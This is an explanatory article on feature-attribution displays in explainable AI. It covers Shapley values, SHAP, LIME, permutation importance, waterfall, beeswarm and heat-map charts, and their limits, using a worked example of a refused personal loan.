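# Using dashboards and heat maps to show how input variables influence a model's decisions

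## What the displays show

A machine-learning model turns information about a case into a prediction, and the people who build it, use it or are affected by its results often want to know which information mattered. A bar chart can rank the inputs of a credit model by their influence. A heat map can colour the areas of an X-ray that raised a model's estimate of disease. A dashboard puts such charts on one screen, usually with controls for picking a case or a group of cases. These displays are part of explainable AI, or explainability, a field that also includes written explanations and models simple enough to read directly.

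### A refused loan

Suppose a woman asks her bank for a small personal loan. She earns £32,000 a year, her debts come to 45% of her income, and she missed one payment in the past year. The bank's software estimates a 38% chance that she will default. The bank rejects everyone above 25%, so it rejects her, and she asks why.

Software sometimes decides a case like hers without another person involved. In 2025 the European Central Bank (ECB) held workshops on AI with 13 of the banks it supervises. According to the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), the banks' credit models mostly support a human decision, except that small retail loans are automated "sometimes" on one slide and "often" on another. Mistakes are a particular worry for people lenders call "thin file", whose credit history is too sparse to judge. Models can use other kinds of data instead, but they may get the answer wrong,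 which is why International Banker's *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable* (2026) treats the chance to see and challenge a rejection as crucial.

A model is a rule that turns inputs into an output. Usually software fits the rule to records of past cases, and the result is far too long to read. Gradient boosting, which adds up the results of many small decision trees, was the most common type in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), at 32% of reported uses. The bank in the example has a model short enough to write out. It starts everyone at 6%, then adds 8 percentage points for an income below £25,000, 8 for debts above 40% of income and 16 for a missed payment in the past year. It adds another 8 if an applicant has both high debts and a missed payment. The woman has both, so her total is 6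 + 8 + 16 + 8 = 38%.

Income, debts and missed payments are the model's input variables, which engineers also call features. An input variable is often a summary of raw records. In *Trust and understanding of AI Models' predictions through Customer Insights*, a Microsoft blog post about software that predicts customer behavior, Gutierrez Munoz, Guy and Kellaway give the example of an engineer reducing a list of transactions to the number in the last thirty days. They also point out that a business user will struggle with a chart whose longest bar is labeled "avg_trans_last_3_months", so their engineers work with writers to give every feature a readable name.

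The model's output is the 38%, and the refusal follows from the 25% limit the bank chose. A chart can accurately show what influenced the 38% without showing whether 25% is a sensible limit.

### Attributions and the cases behind them

An attribution is a number that expresses how much one input variable influenced an output, according to a stated method. Most attributions make sense only relative to a set of comparison cases, called the reference data. For the woman's loan, these are four past applicants.

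| Past applicant | Income below £25,000 | Debts above 40% of income | Missed payment | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | no | no | 6% |
| B | yes | no | no | 14% |
| C | no | yes | no | 14% |
| D | yes | no | yes | 30% |

The model's average output over these four, 16%, is the base value. The woman's 38% is 22 points higher, and the attributions divide those points among her three input variables: +16 for the missed payment, +10 for her debts and −4 for her income. These numbers are Shapley values, which average a variable's contribution over all the orders in which the variables could be revealed. The Bureau of AI's *SHAP Values*, a glossary entry for people who manage model risk, compares them to forces that push a prediction up or down from the baseline until they balance at the final output.

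The model only penalises low incomes, but the woman's income still receives a −4 because two of the four past applicants carry that penalty and she does not. Relative to them, her income counts in her favour. If the bank had compared her only with people who earn more than £25,000, income would have received a 0. The +16 for the missed payment equals the 16 points in the rule only by coincidence. The missed payment loses some credit because applicant D had also missed one, and gains half of the 8 points that it shares with her debts.

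A chart of those three numbers would be a local display, because it would cover a single decision. A global display summarises the model over many decisions. Gutierrez Munoz and colleagues build a global display from local results by calculating each feature's influence on each customer's score and then aggregating. For the four past applicants, averaging the absolute size of each feature's contributions gives 6.5 points for missed payments, 4 for income and 3.5 for debts. Income therefore ranks second for the model in general but last for the woman. A loan officer who used the global chart to explain her refusal would discuss her income, even though it was the only feature that helped her.

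### The main forms

Ranked bars are the most common display. In a local display, each bar shows the direction of an input's effect as well as its size. Gutierrez Munoz and colleagues describe a model of customer churn (the risk that a customer leaves) in which many calls to support might make a customer 13% more likely to leave, while frequent purchases might make the same customer 5% less likely to leave. Global bars commonly show only size. In the loan example, the single 4-point bar for income does not show that income raised the predicted risk for two applicants and lowered it for two others.

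An effect curve shows how the output changes as one input variable changes. For the woman, with her income and missed payment held fixed, the curve for debts stays at 22% until debts reach 40% of income, then jumps to 38% and stays there. The bank's limit of 25% falls between these two values. She could learn from the bar for debts that they counted against her by 10 points, and from the curve that the bank would have lent her the money if her debts had been 40% of her income or less.

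A bar chart doesn't suit a photograph, because the input variables are pixels and the chart would need a million bars. Designers instead turn each attribution into a colour and lay the colours over the picture, so a doctor might see a red patch over one corner of a lung. In text, they put a tint behind each word. The Microsoft product that Gutierrez Munoz and colleagues describe includes a model that judges whether a customer's comment is favourable. The model has thousands of features, and its developers use a method called integrated gradients to find which words in a sentence contributed most to the score. Heat maps also work on grids. A grid with five applicants down the side and three input variables across the top would have fifteen coloured cells, and a reader could spot the unusual applicant without reading a number.

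Dashboards can combine these displays. Microsoft's *Explain and interpret a model* introduces the Responsible AI dashboard, using a model that predicts whether diabetic patients will return to hospital. One component shows which features had the most influence across all patients and which mattered most for any single patient the user selects. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025), which drew on the same 13 workshops, reported that banks had central dashboards showing how models were behaving. The ECB found that in some banks a central team supplies the model together with a dashboard of standard performance indicators. Some of these bank dashboards may track accuracy and alerts without showing any attributions.

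### The model, the data and the world

A bar beside "missed payment" indicates that the missed payment raised this model's output. Readers may conclude from it that missed payments lead to default, but attributions describe only the model.

What the displays show can differ from what the data contain. Gutierrez Munoz and colleagues give the example of a customer's city and postcode, which carry such similar information that removing one doesn't hurt the model's predictions but removing both does. A model that receives both could use only the city. A display would then correctly show that the postcode has no influence on the model, although in the records it predicts the outcome about as well as the city does. Someone who wants to know which facts go along with default among past borrowers should analyse the records directly.

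Attributions don't show what causes the outcome a model predicts. If the woman persuades the bank to remove the missed payment from her file as a goodwill gesture, the model's output falls from 38% to 14% and she gets her loan, but her wages, debts and ability to repay stay the same. The attribution was right about the model, but it gave no information on whether missing a payment makes people default or whether something else, such as losing a job, causes both.

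This distinction matters most when a display shows something alarming. Microsoft gives the example of a model that uses race or gender to predict how long a diabetic patient will stay in hospital, and rightly calls this a red flag to investigate the model. The chart would be a good reason to find out why the model relies on race or gender, but it would be poor evidence that either affects recovery.

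### Who reads them

Developers read the displays most often, mostly to find mistakes. Microsoft lists "Why did my model make this mistake?" among the questions its dashboard should help answer. Gutierrez Munoz and colleagues recommend an early "sniff test" to check whether any obviously important feature has no influence, which may mean that something went wrong when the team loaded or cleaned the data.

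Larger firms then hand the model to validators, employees who did not help build it and who decide whether its design is sound enough to use. Validators care less about one odd prediction than about whether the model uses its inputs sensibly across the whole range of customers, so global bars and effect curves suit their work.

Front-line staff deal with one case at a time and have little time for it. A fraud investigator who receives an alert wants to know what triggered it and whether to block the payment. A doctor wants to know whether to trust the model about this patient. The ECB noticed that the banks understood human involvement in very different ways. At some of them, it meant explaining a credit decision to a customer who asked, and staff doing that need a display mainly to tell them what to say.

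The customer wants to know what counted against her, whether the bank had its facts right, and what she could change. Supervisors ask more broadly whether the bank understands its model well enough to answer for it. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) report in *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, that the International Association of Insurance Supervisors advises that auditors and supervisors need fuller technical information than policyholders do. They also found no agreed definition of explainability. American bank regulators define it as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs, which a developer could satisfy with a chart. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, asks that the people affected be able to understand how the outcome came about, and a chart that satisfies an engineer may not help them do that at all.

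### Origins and present use

The mathematics behind some of these displays dates from 1953, when the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players according to what each one contributed. Modern displays spread after 2016, when Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin released LIME, a method that makes many small changes to one case, records how the model's output responds, and fits a simple model to the results. A year later Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee released SHAP, which treats input variables as the players in Shapley's game. They showed that LIME and several other methods share one underlying form, and their free software library calculates the numbers and draws the charts. That year Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues also presented Grad-CAM, which colours the regions of an image that count most towards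 a given label.

The best recent count of firms using such tools is a 2024 survey of 118 British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Three quarters of the firms were using AI. Of those, 81% used some explainability method and more than half used three or more. Feature importance, a general ranking of input variables, was the most common at 72%, followed by SHAP at 64%. Singh and colleagues also found that most of the 13 banks they studied used explainability tools, but they caution against generalising from so few.

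These percentages count firms, so a bank that runs SHAP on one model out of fifty counts the same as a bank that runs it on all of them. They also don't measure how often a loan officer or a customer sees the result. The figures are two years old, and the models have changed since. A new edition of the survey came out in October 2026, and 86% of its 196 respondents used AI. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) advises care in comparing the two editions because the respondents and the scope of the questions changed. Generative AI, which writes text or makes images, now accounts for 56% of the systems that firms report, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). In 2024 the nearest equivalent, foundation models, made up 17% of uses. A ranked bar chart is of little use for a system that drafts emails, so the share of all AI systems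 that these displays suit has probably shrunk. In lending, however, none of the 13 banks in the ECB's workshops used generative AI for credit scoring. They preferred established techniques that take a list of named input variables, as the model in the loan example does.

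## Choosing the question and calculating the scores

A bank that asks which input influenced a credit score might want to know how far each input moved one applicant's score from the average, how much accuracy the model loses when an input carries no information, or how the score responds when an input changes slightly. Each question has its own method, and an input that ranks first by one method can get a zero from another.

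The differences are easiest to see in a model even smaller than the one that refused the woman her loan. This one awards points for creditworthiness, so a high score is good:

$$\text{score} = 40 + 20\,\text{income} + 10\,\text{savings} + 20\,(\text{income} \times \text{savings})$$

The income input is 1 if the applicant has a steady income and 0 otherwise, and the savings input works the same way. The last term is an interaction, which gives extra points to applicants who have both. An applicant with neither scores 40, one with only savings 50, one with only an income 60, and one with both 90. The applicant in this example has both.

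### Contribution relative to the average

Suppose the reference data contain all four kinds of applicant in equal numbers, so that income and savings are independent. The base value is then 60, and the applicant's output of 90 is 30 points higher. The Shapley method divides these 30 points between her inputs by revealing the inputs one at a time and recording how the average output changes.

If income comes first, the average rises from 60 to 75, because people with an income receive a score of either 60 or 90. Revealing her savings then adds the other 15 points. If savings come first, the average rises from 60 to 70, and income adds the remaining 20. Income therefore contributes 15 points in the first order and 20 in the second, an average of 17.5. Savings contribute 15 and 10, an average of 12.5.

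For a model with $M$ inputs, the formula for input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is a group of inputs already revealed, and $v(S)$ is the model's average output when the inputs in $S$ take the applicant's values and the rest take values from the reference data. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$. With two inputs, it is always one half.

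This formula is appealing because it is the only one that meets certain conditions. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) uses three: the contributions and the base value must add up to the output; an absent input must get a contribution of zero; and if a model changes so that an input makes at least as much difference as before in every combination, that input's contribution must not fall. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves a version with a fourth condition, a restricted form of symmetry. Both theorems take $v$ as given, so someone still has to choose the reference data and decide how they fill in the missing inputs.

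*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists common choices of reference, including a record of zeros, the population average and a sample of the training data. In the small model, a record of zeros represents an applicant with no income or savings. With that applicant as the reference, the base value is 40, income contributes 30 points and savings contribute 20. If the reference is instead someone with an income but no savings, the base value is 60, income contributes nothing and savings contribute 30 points. A chart of contributions should therefore name its reference data.

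If the applicant lost her income, her score would fall by 40 points, from 90 to 50, even though income's contribution is only 17.5. The two numbers differ because the contribution is measured from the average applicant and gives savings half the credit for the interaction. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model has to be additive for contributions to track changes in the output. An additive model is a sum of separate functions of one input each, so when one input changes, its contribution changes by exactly as much as the output does. Most models that people want explained have interactions, so they don't meet this condition.

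### Accuracy lost when an input is scrambled

Permutation importance starts from past cases whose outcomes are known. An analyst measures the model's error on them, shuffles one column so that each person gets somebody else's value, runs the model again and measures how much the error has grown. *Quantifying the Reliance of Black-Box Decision-Makers on Variables of Interest* (2024) traces the method to the statistician Leo Breiman's work of 2001 and notes that it needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works on a model whose insides nobody can see. As a formula, for input $j$,

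$$I_j = \mathbb{E}\bigl[L\bigl(y, f(\tilde{x}_j, x_{-j})\bigr)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[L\bigl(y, f(x)\bigr)\bigr]$$

where $y$ is the true outcome, $L$ is the measure of error, $\tilde{x}_j$ is the scrambled value and $x_{-j}$ stands for the other inputs. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) calls this quantity model reliance and also allows a ratio of the two errors in place of the difference.

Suppose the bank lends to anyone who scores 55 or more, and its records show that everyone with a steady income repaid and everyone else defaulted. The model's decisions are then 100% accurate. Half the applicants have a steady income, so shuffling that column gives about half of them the wrong value, and accuracy falls to about 50%. Shuffling savings moves scores between 40 and 50 or between 60 and 90, but never across 55, so no decision changes. Savings therefore have a permutation importance of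 zero, although they contributed 12.5 points to the applicant's score.

Savings' score of zero depends on measuring error by the final decision. If the bank used the model's scores to set interest rates and measured error in pounds, shuffling savings could increase the error a great deal. The method also can't explain the decision on a new applicant, because nobody yet knows whether she will repay.

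Permutation importance takes little computation because the bank never refits its model. With 30 inputs and ten shuffles of each, it runs the existing model over the test cases 300 times. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) contrasts this with a procedure that fits a model twice, with and without an input, and compares the errors. The second procedure shows whether the bank could manage without the input, not whether its current model relies on it. In the earlier example of a customer's city and postcode, a model that used only the postcode would do badly with shuffled postcodes, but a model refitted without the postcode would do just as well by using the city.

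### Response to a small change

The simplest measure of sensitivity is a slope. An analyst changes one input by a small amount $h$, leaves the others alone and divides the change in the output by $h$:

$$\text{slope}_j \approx \frac{f(x_j + h,\, x_{-j}) - f(x_j,\, x_{-j})}{h}$$

This takes one extra run of the model per input. In neural networks, software can calculate all the slopes in a single backward pass, so many heat maps for images and text start from these slopes.

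Slopes don't reliably show an input's influence when a model's output changes in steps. The refused woman's debts added 10 points to her estimated risk, but her effect curve is flat around 45%, so the slope there is zero. Both numbers are right, because her debts raise the estimate substantially but paying off a little would not lower it. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) point out in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that the output of models made of decision trees is always flat except at the thresholds where it jumps. This includes gradient boosting models.

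LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, looks at a wider area, by fitting a simple model to the outputs for many invented cases nearby. In the version that Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, describe, the simple model is linear, the closest cases get the most weight, and the coefficients are the scores. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

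$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\bigl[f(z) - g(z)\bigr]^2 + \Omega(g)$$

where each $z$ is an invented case, $\pi(z)$ is its weight and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty that keeps $g$ simple, for example by limiting it to a few inputs. For a piece of text, LIME deletes words instead of nudging numbers, so a coefficient there measures the effect of a word's presence. The cost is one run of the model per invented case, often several thousand for each decision.

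Collaris and colleagues read LIME's coefficients as rates of change, and conclude that a small change to an important input will affect the output, which they say SHAP doesn't guarantee. In the woman's case, this depends heavily on the size of the neighbourhood. Suppose the software varies only her debts. If it draws cases between 43% and 47%, they all get a risk of 38% and LIME's coefficient is zero. If it draws evenly from 35% to 55% and weights the cases equally, a quarter of them fall below the step, and the best straight line rises by 0.9 points of risk for each percentage point of debt. That line predicts that cutting her debts from 45% to 40% would lower her risk by 4.5 points, but the actual drop would be 16 points. There is no rule for choosing the right width. The cases are also drawn at random, so two runs can give different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*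 (2019) warns against overlooking this and other sources of uncertainty.

### How SHAP approximates the sum

The Shapley formula uses $v(S)$ for every group of inputs, and $M$ inputs form $2^M$ groups. The two-input example has only four groups, but thirty inputs form more than a billion, and calculating $v(S)$ for each group requires an average over the reference data.

Software can estimate Shapley values by sampling. It picks a random order of the inputs and a random reference case, then changes the reference case's inputs to the applicant's one at a time, recording how much the output changes each time. Each input's average change over many orders approaches its Shapley value. With 30 inputs, a thousand orders take about 31,000 runs of the model, and halving the error takes about four times as many.

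Lundberg and Lee found a more economical way, Kernel SHAP, by connecting Shapley values to LIME. Kernel SHAP treats each group of inputs as a row in a table, with a 1 for every input that takes the applicant's value, a 0 for every input that comes from the reference data, and the average output at the end. It then fits a weighted linear regression to the rows, as LIME does. Ribeiro and colleagues had chosen LIME's weights by rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee proved that one particular set of weights makes the coefficients equal the Shapley values:

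$$\pi(S) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}$$

With ten inputs, a group of one or nine gets 70 times the weight of a group of five. The smallest and largest groups get the most weight because an input's effect is easiest to isolate when almost none or almost all of the other inputs are present. The answer would be exact if the table had all $2^M$ rows. In practice, the software samples some of the rows and estimates all the contributions together, which needs fewer runs than estimating each one separately.

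The Kernel SHAP formula gives infinite weight to the empty group and the full group, so the software forces the regression to match the base value and the applicant's output exactly. The bars in a Kernel SHAP chart therefore always add up to the difference between those two values, even when the sample was too small to estimate the individual bars accurately.

Some models allow shortcuts. In a linear model, the contribution of input $j$ is its coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the average, $w_j(x_j - \bar{x}_j)$, and no sampling is needed. For models made of decision trees, the Interventional Tree Explainer algorithm calculates exact values from the trees. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* applies it to predictions of complications during operations.

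### Correlated inputs

All these versions of SHAP have to fill in values for the inputs they haven't revealed yet. There is only one sensible way to do this when inputs are independent, but real inputs rarely are. Suppose that half the people in the reference data have both a steady income and savings, and the other half have neither. The reference applicants now score either 40 or 90, and the base value is 65.

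In the interventional version of SHAP, the software draws savings values without regard to income, while in the observational, or conditional, version it draws them only from people whose income matches the applicant's. The table shows the average output at each stage.

| Inputs revealed | Independent inputs | Coinciding inputs, interventional | Coinciding inputs, observational |
|---|---|---|---|
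| None | 60 | 65 | 65 |
| Income only | 75 | 75 | 90 |
| Savings only | 70 | 70 | 90 |
| Both | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| **Contribution of income** | **17.5** | **15** | **12.5** |
| **Contribution of savings** | **12.5** | **10** | **12.5** |

In the middle column, half the cases used to calculate the 75 have an income but no savings, and half the cases used to calculate the 70 have savings but no income. Nobody in the data has one without the other. The observational version avoids these cases because everyone with an income also has savings. In that version, whichever input comes first gets all 25 points, so each input averages 12.5 across the two orders.

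The imaginary applicants can change how many points each input gets. Suppose a second bank uses the formula 40 + 50 × savings, and everyone in the reference data gets the same score from both banks. Interventional SHAP gives income 15 points at the first bank and none at the second, where savings get all 25. Observational SHAP gives each input 12.5 points at both banks, even though the second bank doesn't use income.

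Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that each version suits a different purpose. Someone who has been refused a loan wants to know how this particular model works, so an input that the model ignores should get zero. The researchers fitted a model to loans from the online lender LendingClub and ranked each applicant's inputs by both versions. They then set up to ten inputs to their averages, one at a time, from the top of each ranking. The predicted odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. That result was close to guaranteed, because in a linear model like theirs the interventional value is the effect of setting an input to its average. Still, the test shows that the other version leads applicants to change things that the model doesn't use.

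A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug's success wants to find every gene that carries relevant information. One model may not use them all, because several models might predict equally well from different genes. Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a type of model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes. Switching to a model that spreads its weight across correlated genes was another way to account for the correlations in the data.

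Observational values can also show when a model's inputs act as a substitute for a variable it doesn't contain. In a model that predicted deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, Chen and colleagues found that body mass index received credit although it wasn't an input. A bank could use the same effect to check whether its model's inputs act as a substitute for ethnicity, though checking the correlations directly would be simpler.

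The observational version is much harder to calculate, because it requires estimating how every group of inputs depends on every other. Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP this way and assumed independence as an approximation. SHAP's developers later came to favour the interventional version in its own right, and *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) reports that the most widely used software calculates it. Most SHAP charts are therefore true to the model, and their scores depend partly on its outputs for imaginary applicants. The interventional version is the better choice for explaining a refused loan, provided the bank checks how its model treats combinations of inputs that were rare in its training data.

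Shuffling a column also creates imaginary applicants. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) shows that this does little harm in a linear model, where the expected rise in squared error depends only on an input's coefficient and how widely the input varies. A flexible model can predict anything where it has no data, and its errors there may have no bearing on how well it handles real applicants. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, call unrestricted shuffling flawed and propose replacements, one of which redraws an input so that it stays consistent with the others. In the loan data where income and savings coincide, that method would give both inputs an importance of zero, since neither adds anything once the other is known. Someone who saw only those scores might wrongly conclude that the bank could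 drop both inputs.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In the example of the two banks, a ranking faithful to the first bank's model puts income above savings, and one faithful to the second bank's model puts savings above income. A ranking that stays the same for both must either misdescribe one of the models or leave income and savings tied.

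### What a contribution cannot reveal

Many readers of a SHAP chart want to predict how the model's score would respond to a change in an input. For example, if savings contributed +30, they may want to know whether more savings would raise the score further. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for flexible models, the contributions alone can be no better than random guessing for making such predictions.

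Their theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output and the base value. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate parts, the model's attributions are the sum of the parts' attributions. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, which adds up slopes along a path from a reference case to the real one. The theorem also assumes that the set of possible models is moderately rich, which neural networks easily satisfy.

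Suppose a model's only input is savings in pounds. The applicant has £5,000, her score is 90 and the average is 60, so any complete method must give her savings +30. In one possible model, the score keeps rising after £5,000. In another, it peaks at exactly £5,000 and then falls, and small adjustments to the scores of people with very different savings keep the average at 60. The attribution is +30 in both models, so we can't tell from it whether another £500 would raise her score. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs, because each part of a sum of one-input models can be changed in the same way. The argument requires some reference cases far enough from the applicant for these adjustments.

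A rule might use the attributions to predict whether more savings would raise the score. If, whatever the model, it predicts an increase in at least 80% of the cases where more savings would raise the score, the theorem implies that it also predicts an increase at least 80% of the time for some models where more savings would not help. A person who ignored the chart and predicted an increase at random 80% of the time would do as well. Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to describing a model's behaviour near a case, finding inputs that the model shouldn't rely on, and advising people how to get a different decision.

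The theorem concerns what people can infer from an attribution method that satisfies two requirements, as SHAP does. Sarpong and Commey incorrectly summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. The theorem describes the worst case over all the models that could have produced the same numbers, so it doesn't show that SHAP misleads on every model. It also doesn't make the +30 wrong as an account of the distance from the average.

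Knowing more about the model solves this problem, and Günther and colleagues worked out how much more is needed in their 2025 paper. They call an explanation informative if learning it reduces the complexity of the set of models that might be in use, where complexity is the ability to fit random labels. SHAP values are uninformative if all one knows is that the model is a decision tree of unlimited depth. This is because the values for one applicant depend only on the overall average and on the model's output for cases that share at least one input value with hers, and a deep enough tree can give any output for all other cases. SHAP values become informative if the tree has a known maximum depth. A bank usually knows a good deal about its own model, but a customer who receives only a chart does not.

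The theorem doesn't apply to slopes, because they aren't complete, and for a small enough change in the input to a smooth model they give the right answer by definition. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more practical remedy, which is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model repeatedly to find out. To learn whether another £500 of savings would help, the bank can enter £5,500 instead of £5,000 and read the new score.

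### Cause and effect

Even that test changes only the model's output, as deleting the refused woman's missed payment did. The word "interventional" can suggest more than that. In a footnote to their 2026 paper, Günther and colleagues write that people commonly misinterpret interventional SHAP as revealing real statistical or causal relationships.

In the small loan model, replacing the applicant's income with 0 lowers her score from 90 to 50. If she lost her job, she might also use up her savings, and her next application would then score 40. The model contains no information about how one input affects another. In *Commentary on explainable artificial intelligence methods*, Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023) raise the same objection to LIME, whose coefficients describe a change in one input while all the others stay fixed. They note that medical conditions such as high cholesterol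 and a high body mass index tend to occur together.

An input can receive a large attribution even when it has no relationship with the outcome. Suppose a bank records the total paid into each account, which combines wages and gifts, and also records the gifts separately. Repayment depends only on wages, and gifts are unrelated to both wages and repayment. A good model will subtract the gifts from the total to recover the wages, so an applicant who receives unusually large gifts gets a negative contribution for that input. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists Shapley values, SHAP, LIME and permutation importance among the methods that attribute importance to suppressors. These attributions correctly show that the model uses the gifts, but it would be wrong to conclude from them that gifts make people default.

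The observational version of SHAP doesn't solve this. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, it found more of the genes that mattered, but it did so by sharing credit among genes that vary together, including some that had no effect on the simulated response. Its ranking is a reasonable list of candidates for a laboratory to test.

Comparing models can also show how much attributions can differ from causal effects. Salih and colleagues trained four models to identify people who had suffered a heart attack, using data on 1,500 people. The models were about equally accurate, but when the researchers used LIME to explain each model's prediction for the same person, alcohol consumption pushed two models towards "heart attack" and the other two away from it. That person's drinking can't have both raised and lowered the risk. A researcher would need an experiment or defensible assumptions about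 what causes what to find its actual effect, and the models provide neither.

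## Charts for models that use tables of data

When a model takes a table with one row per applicant and one column per input variable, an attribution method produces a second table of the same shape. Each cell gives one variable's contribution to the model's decision about one applicant. A chart of one decision shows a single row of this second table. A chart of the whole model has to show thousands of rows at once, and the common designs differ mainly in which information they leave out.

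### One decision

The simplest chart of the refused loan has a vertical line at zero and three bars. The bars for the missed payment and debts extend 16 and 10 points to the right, and the bar for income extends 4 points to the left. A reader can see at once what counted against the woman, but can't see that the model started from 16% and finished at 38% unless the designer prints those numbers beside the bars.

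A waterfall plot shows both the base value and the model's output. In the SHAP software's version, the plot starts at the bottom with the base value of 16%. The bar for income runs left from 16% to 12%, the bar for debts runs right from there to 22%, and the bar for the missed payment runs right from 22% to 38%. This layout suits a validator who wants to see how the contributions add up to the output. The intermediate totals mean much less. A reader could easily mistake 22% for the woman's risk without the missed payment, but the model would predict 14% in that case. The 22% appears only because the software puts the largest contribution at the top, and so adds it last.

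A force plot lays the bars end to end on one horizontal scale, meeting at the prediction. For the woman, the bar for debts runs from 12% to 22% and the bar for the missed payment from 22% to 38%, both in red and pointing right. The bar for income runs from 38% to 42%, in blue and pointing left. A small mark shows the base value of 16%, which falls partway along the bar for debts, so no bar starts at the base value. The plot's advantage is that it takes up a single line, so a screen can show many of them stacked.

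A chart's scale can mislead readers. The *waterfall plot* page of SHAP's documentation explains that the default units are log-odds for classifiers built with XGBoost, a popular gradient boosting library. The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln(p/(1-p))$. A bar of +1 in these units raises a risk of 5% to about 13%, but a risk of 50% to 73%. A loan officer who reads the bars as percentage points will misjudge how much each variable changed the predicted risk.

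Models often have far more inputs than a chart has room for. SHAP's charts show ten rows by default, and its waterfall plot merges the smallest contributions into the last row. The documentation's example model predicts whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year in the 1990s, and its last row combines three inputs. A merged row can hide how much each input contributes. Twenty inputs worth +1 point each would add up to more than the missed payment did, and a +3 and a −3 would cancel out, leaving a row of length zero. It helps to show how many inputs the row contains and let the reader expand it.

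Sorting by size puts the biggest influences first, but it can push related inputs down the list. Suppose the bank had recorded the woman's missed payment in two nearly identical columns, and each column received +8. Both would rank below her debts at +10, although together they contributed +16. SHAP's *bar plot* describes a way to find such pairs. The software trains a small model on every pair of inputs to measure how far one can replace the other, then draws a bracket around those that overlap by more than half. In the income data, only marital status and relationship (whether someone is a husband, wife, child and so on) overlap that much. The check needs 66 small models for 12 inputs and 4,950 for 100. A designer who merges a pair into one bar should add the two contributions within each case before averaging over cases, because otherwise a pair whose contributions usually cancel out will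 look important.

SHAP colours contributions red when they raise the output and blue when they lower it. Red suits a rising risk of default, but in a model of house prices it marks the features that raise the estimated price. Collaris and colleagues note that SHAP's colours reverse the usual schemes for positive and negative numbers. A legend in plain words, such as "raised the estimated risk", makes clear what each colour means.

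### Many decisions

The four past applicants in the loan example also have contributions. Every chart of the whole model is built from a table like this one.

| Past applicant | Income | Debts | Missed payment | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | −2 | −4 | 6% |
| B | +4 | −2 | −4 | 14% |
| C | −4 | +7 | −5 | 14% |
| D | +4 | −3 | +13 | 30% |

A ranked bar chart shows the average of the absolute values in each column. As reported earlier, these averages are 6.5 points for missed payments, 4 for income and 3.5 for debts. This chart is the right one for a one-page summary or a quick check that the model relies on sensible inputs.

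A beeswarm plot shows every contribution, with one row per input and one dot per case in each row. A dot's horizontal position is the contribution, and dots with similar values pile up, making the row thicker. The row for missed payments would have three dots bunched between −5 and −4 and a fourth far away at +13. Colour has a different meaning here than in the bar charts. SHAP's *beeswarm plot* explains that it represents the input's value, usually with red for high and blue for low. In the row for income, the two red dots would be on the left and the two blue dots on the right, showing that high incomes lower the estimated risk. In the income model, age ranks first, and its blue dots show that being young lowers the predicted chance of earning more than $50,000.

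The third option is to colour the table itself, as SHAP's *heatmap plot* does. Each column is a case, each row is an input, and the colour of a cell shows the input's contribution. A line above the grid shows the model's output for each case, and bars at the side show each input's overall importance. The software puts cases with similar contributions next to each other, even if their original data differ. Applicants B and C both received 14%, B because of a low income and C because of high debts. The grid would separate them, whereas a list sorted by output would put them side by side. With thousands of applicants, the grid can reveal a whole group whom the model rejects for the same unusual reason. Exact values are hard to read from it because people judge shades of colour less accurately than lengths.

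If the analyst already knows which groups to compare, SHAP can draw separate bars for each group, such as men and women. Otherwise, it can look for groups by fitting a decision tree to the contributions. In the income data, the tree separates people with high capital gains (profits from selling assets such as shares) from everyone else.

### What averages hide

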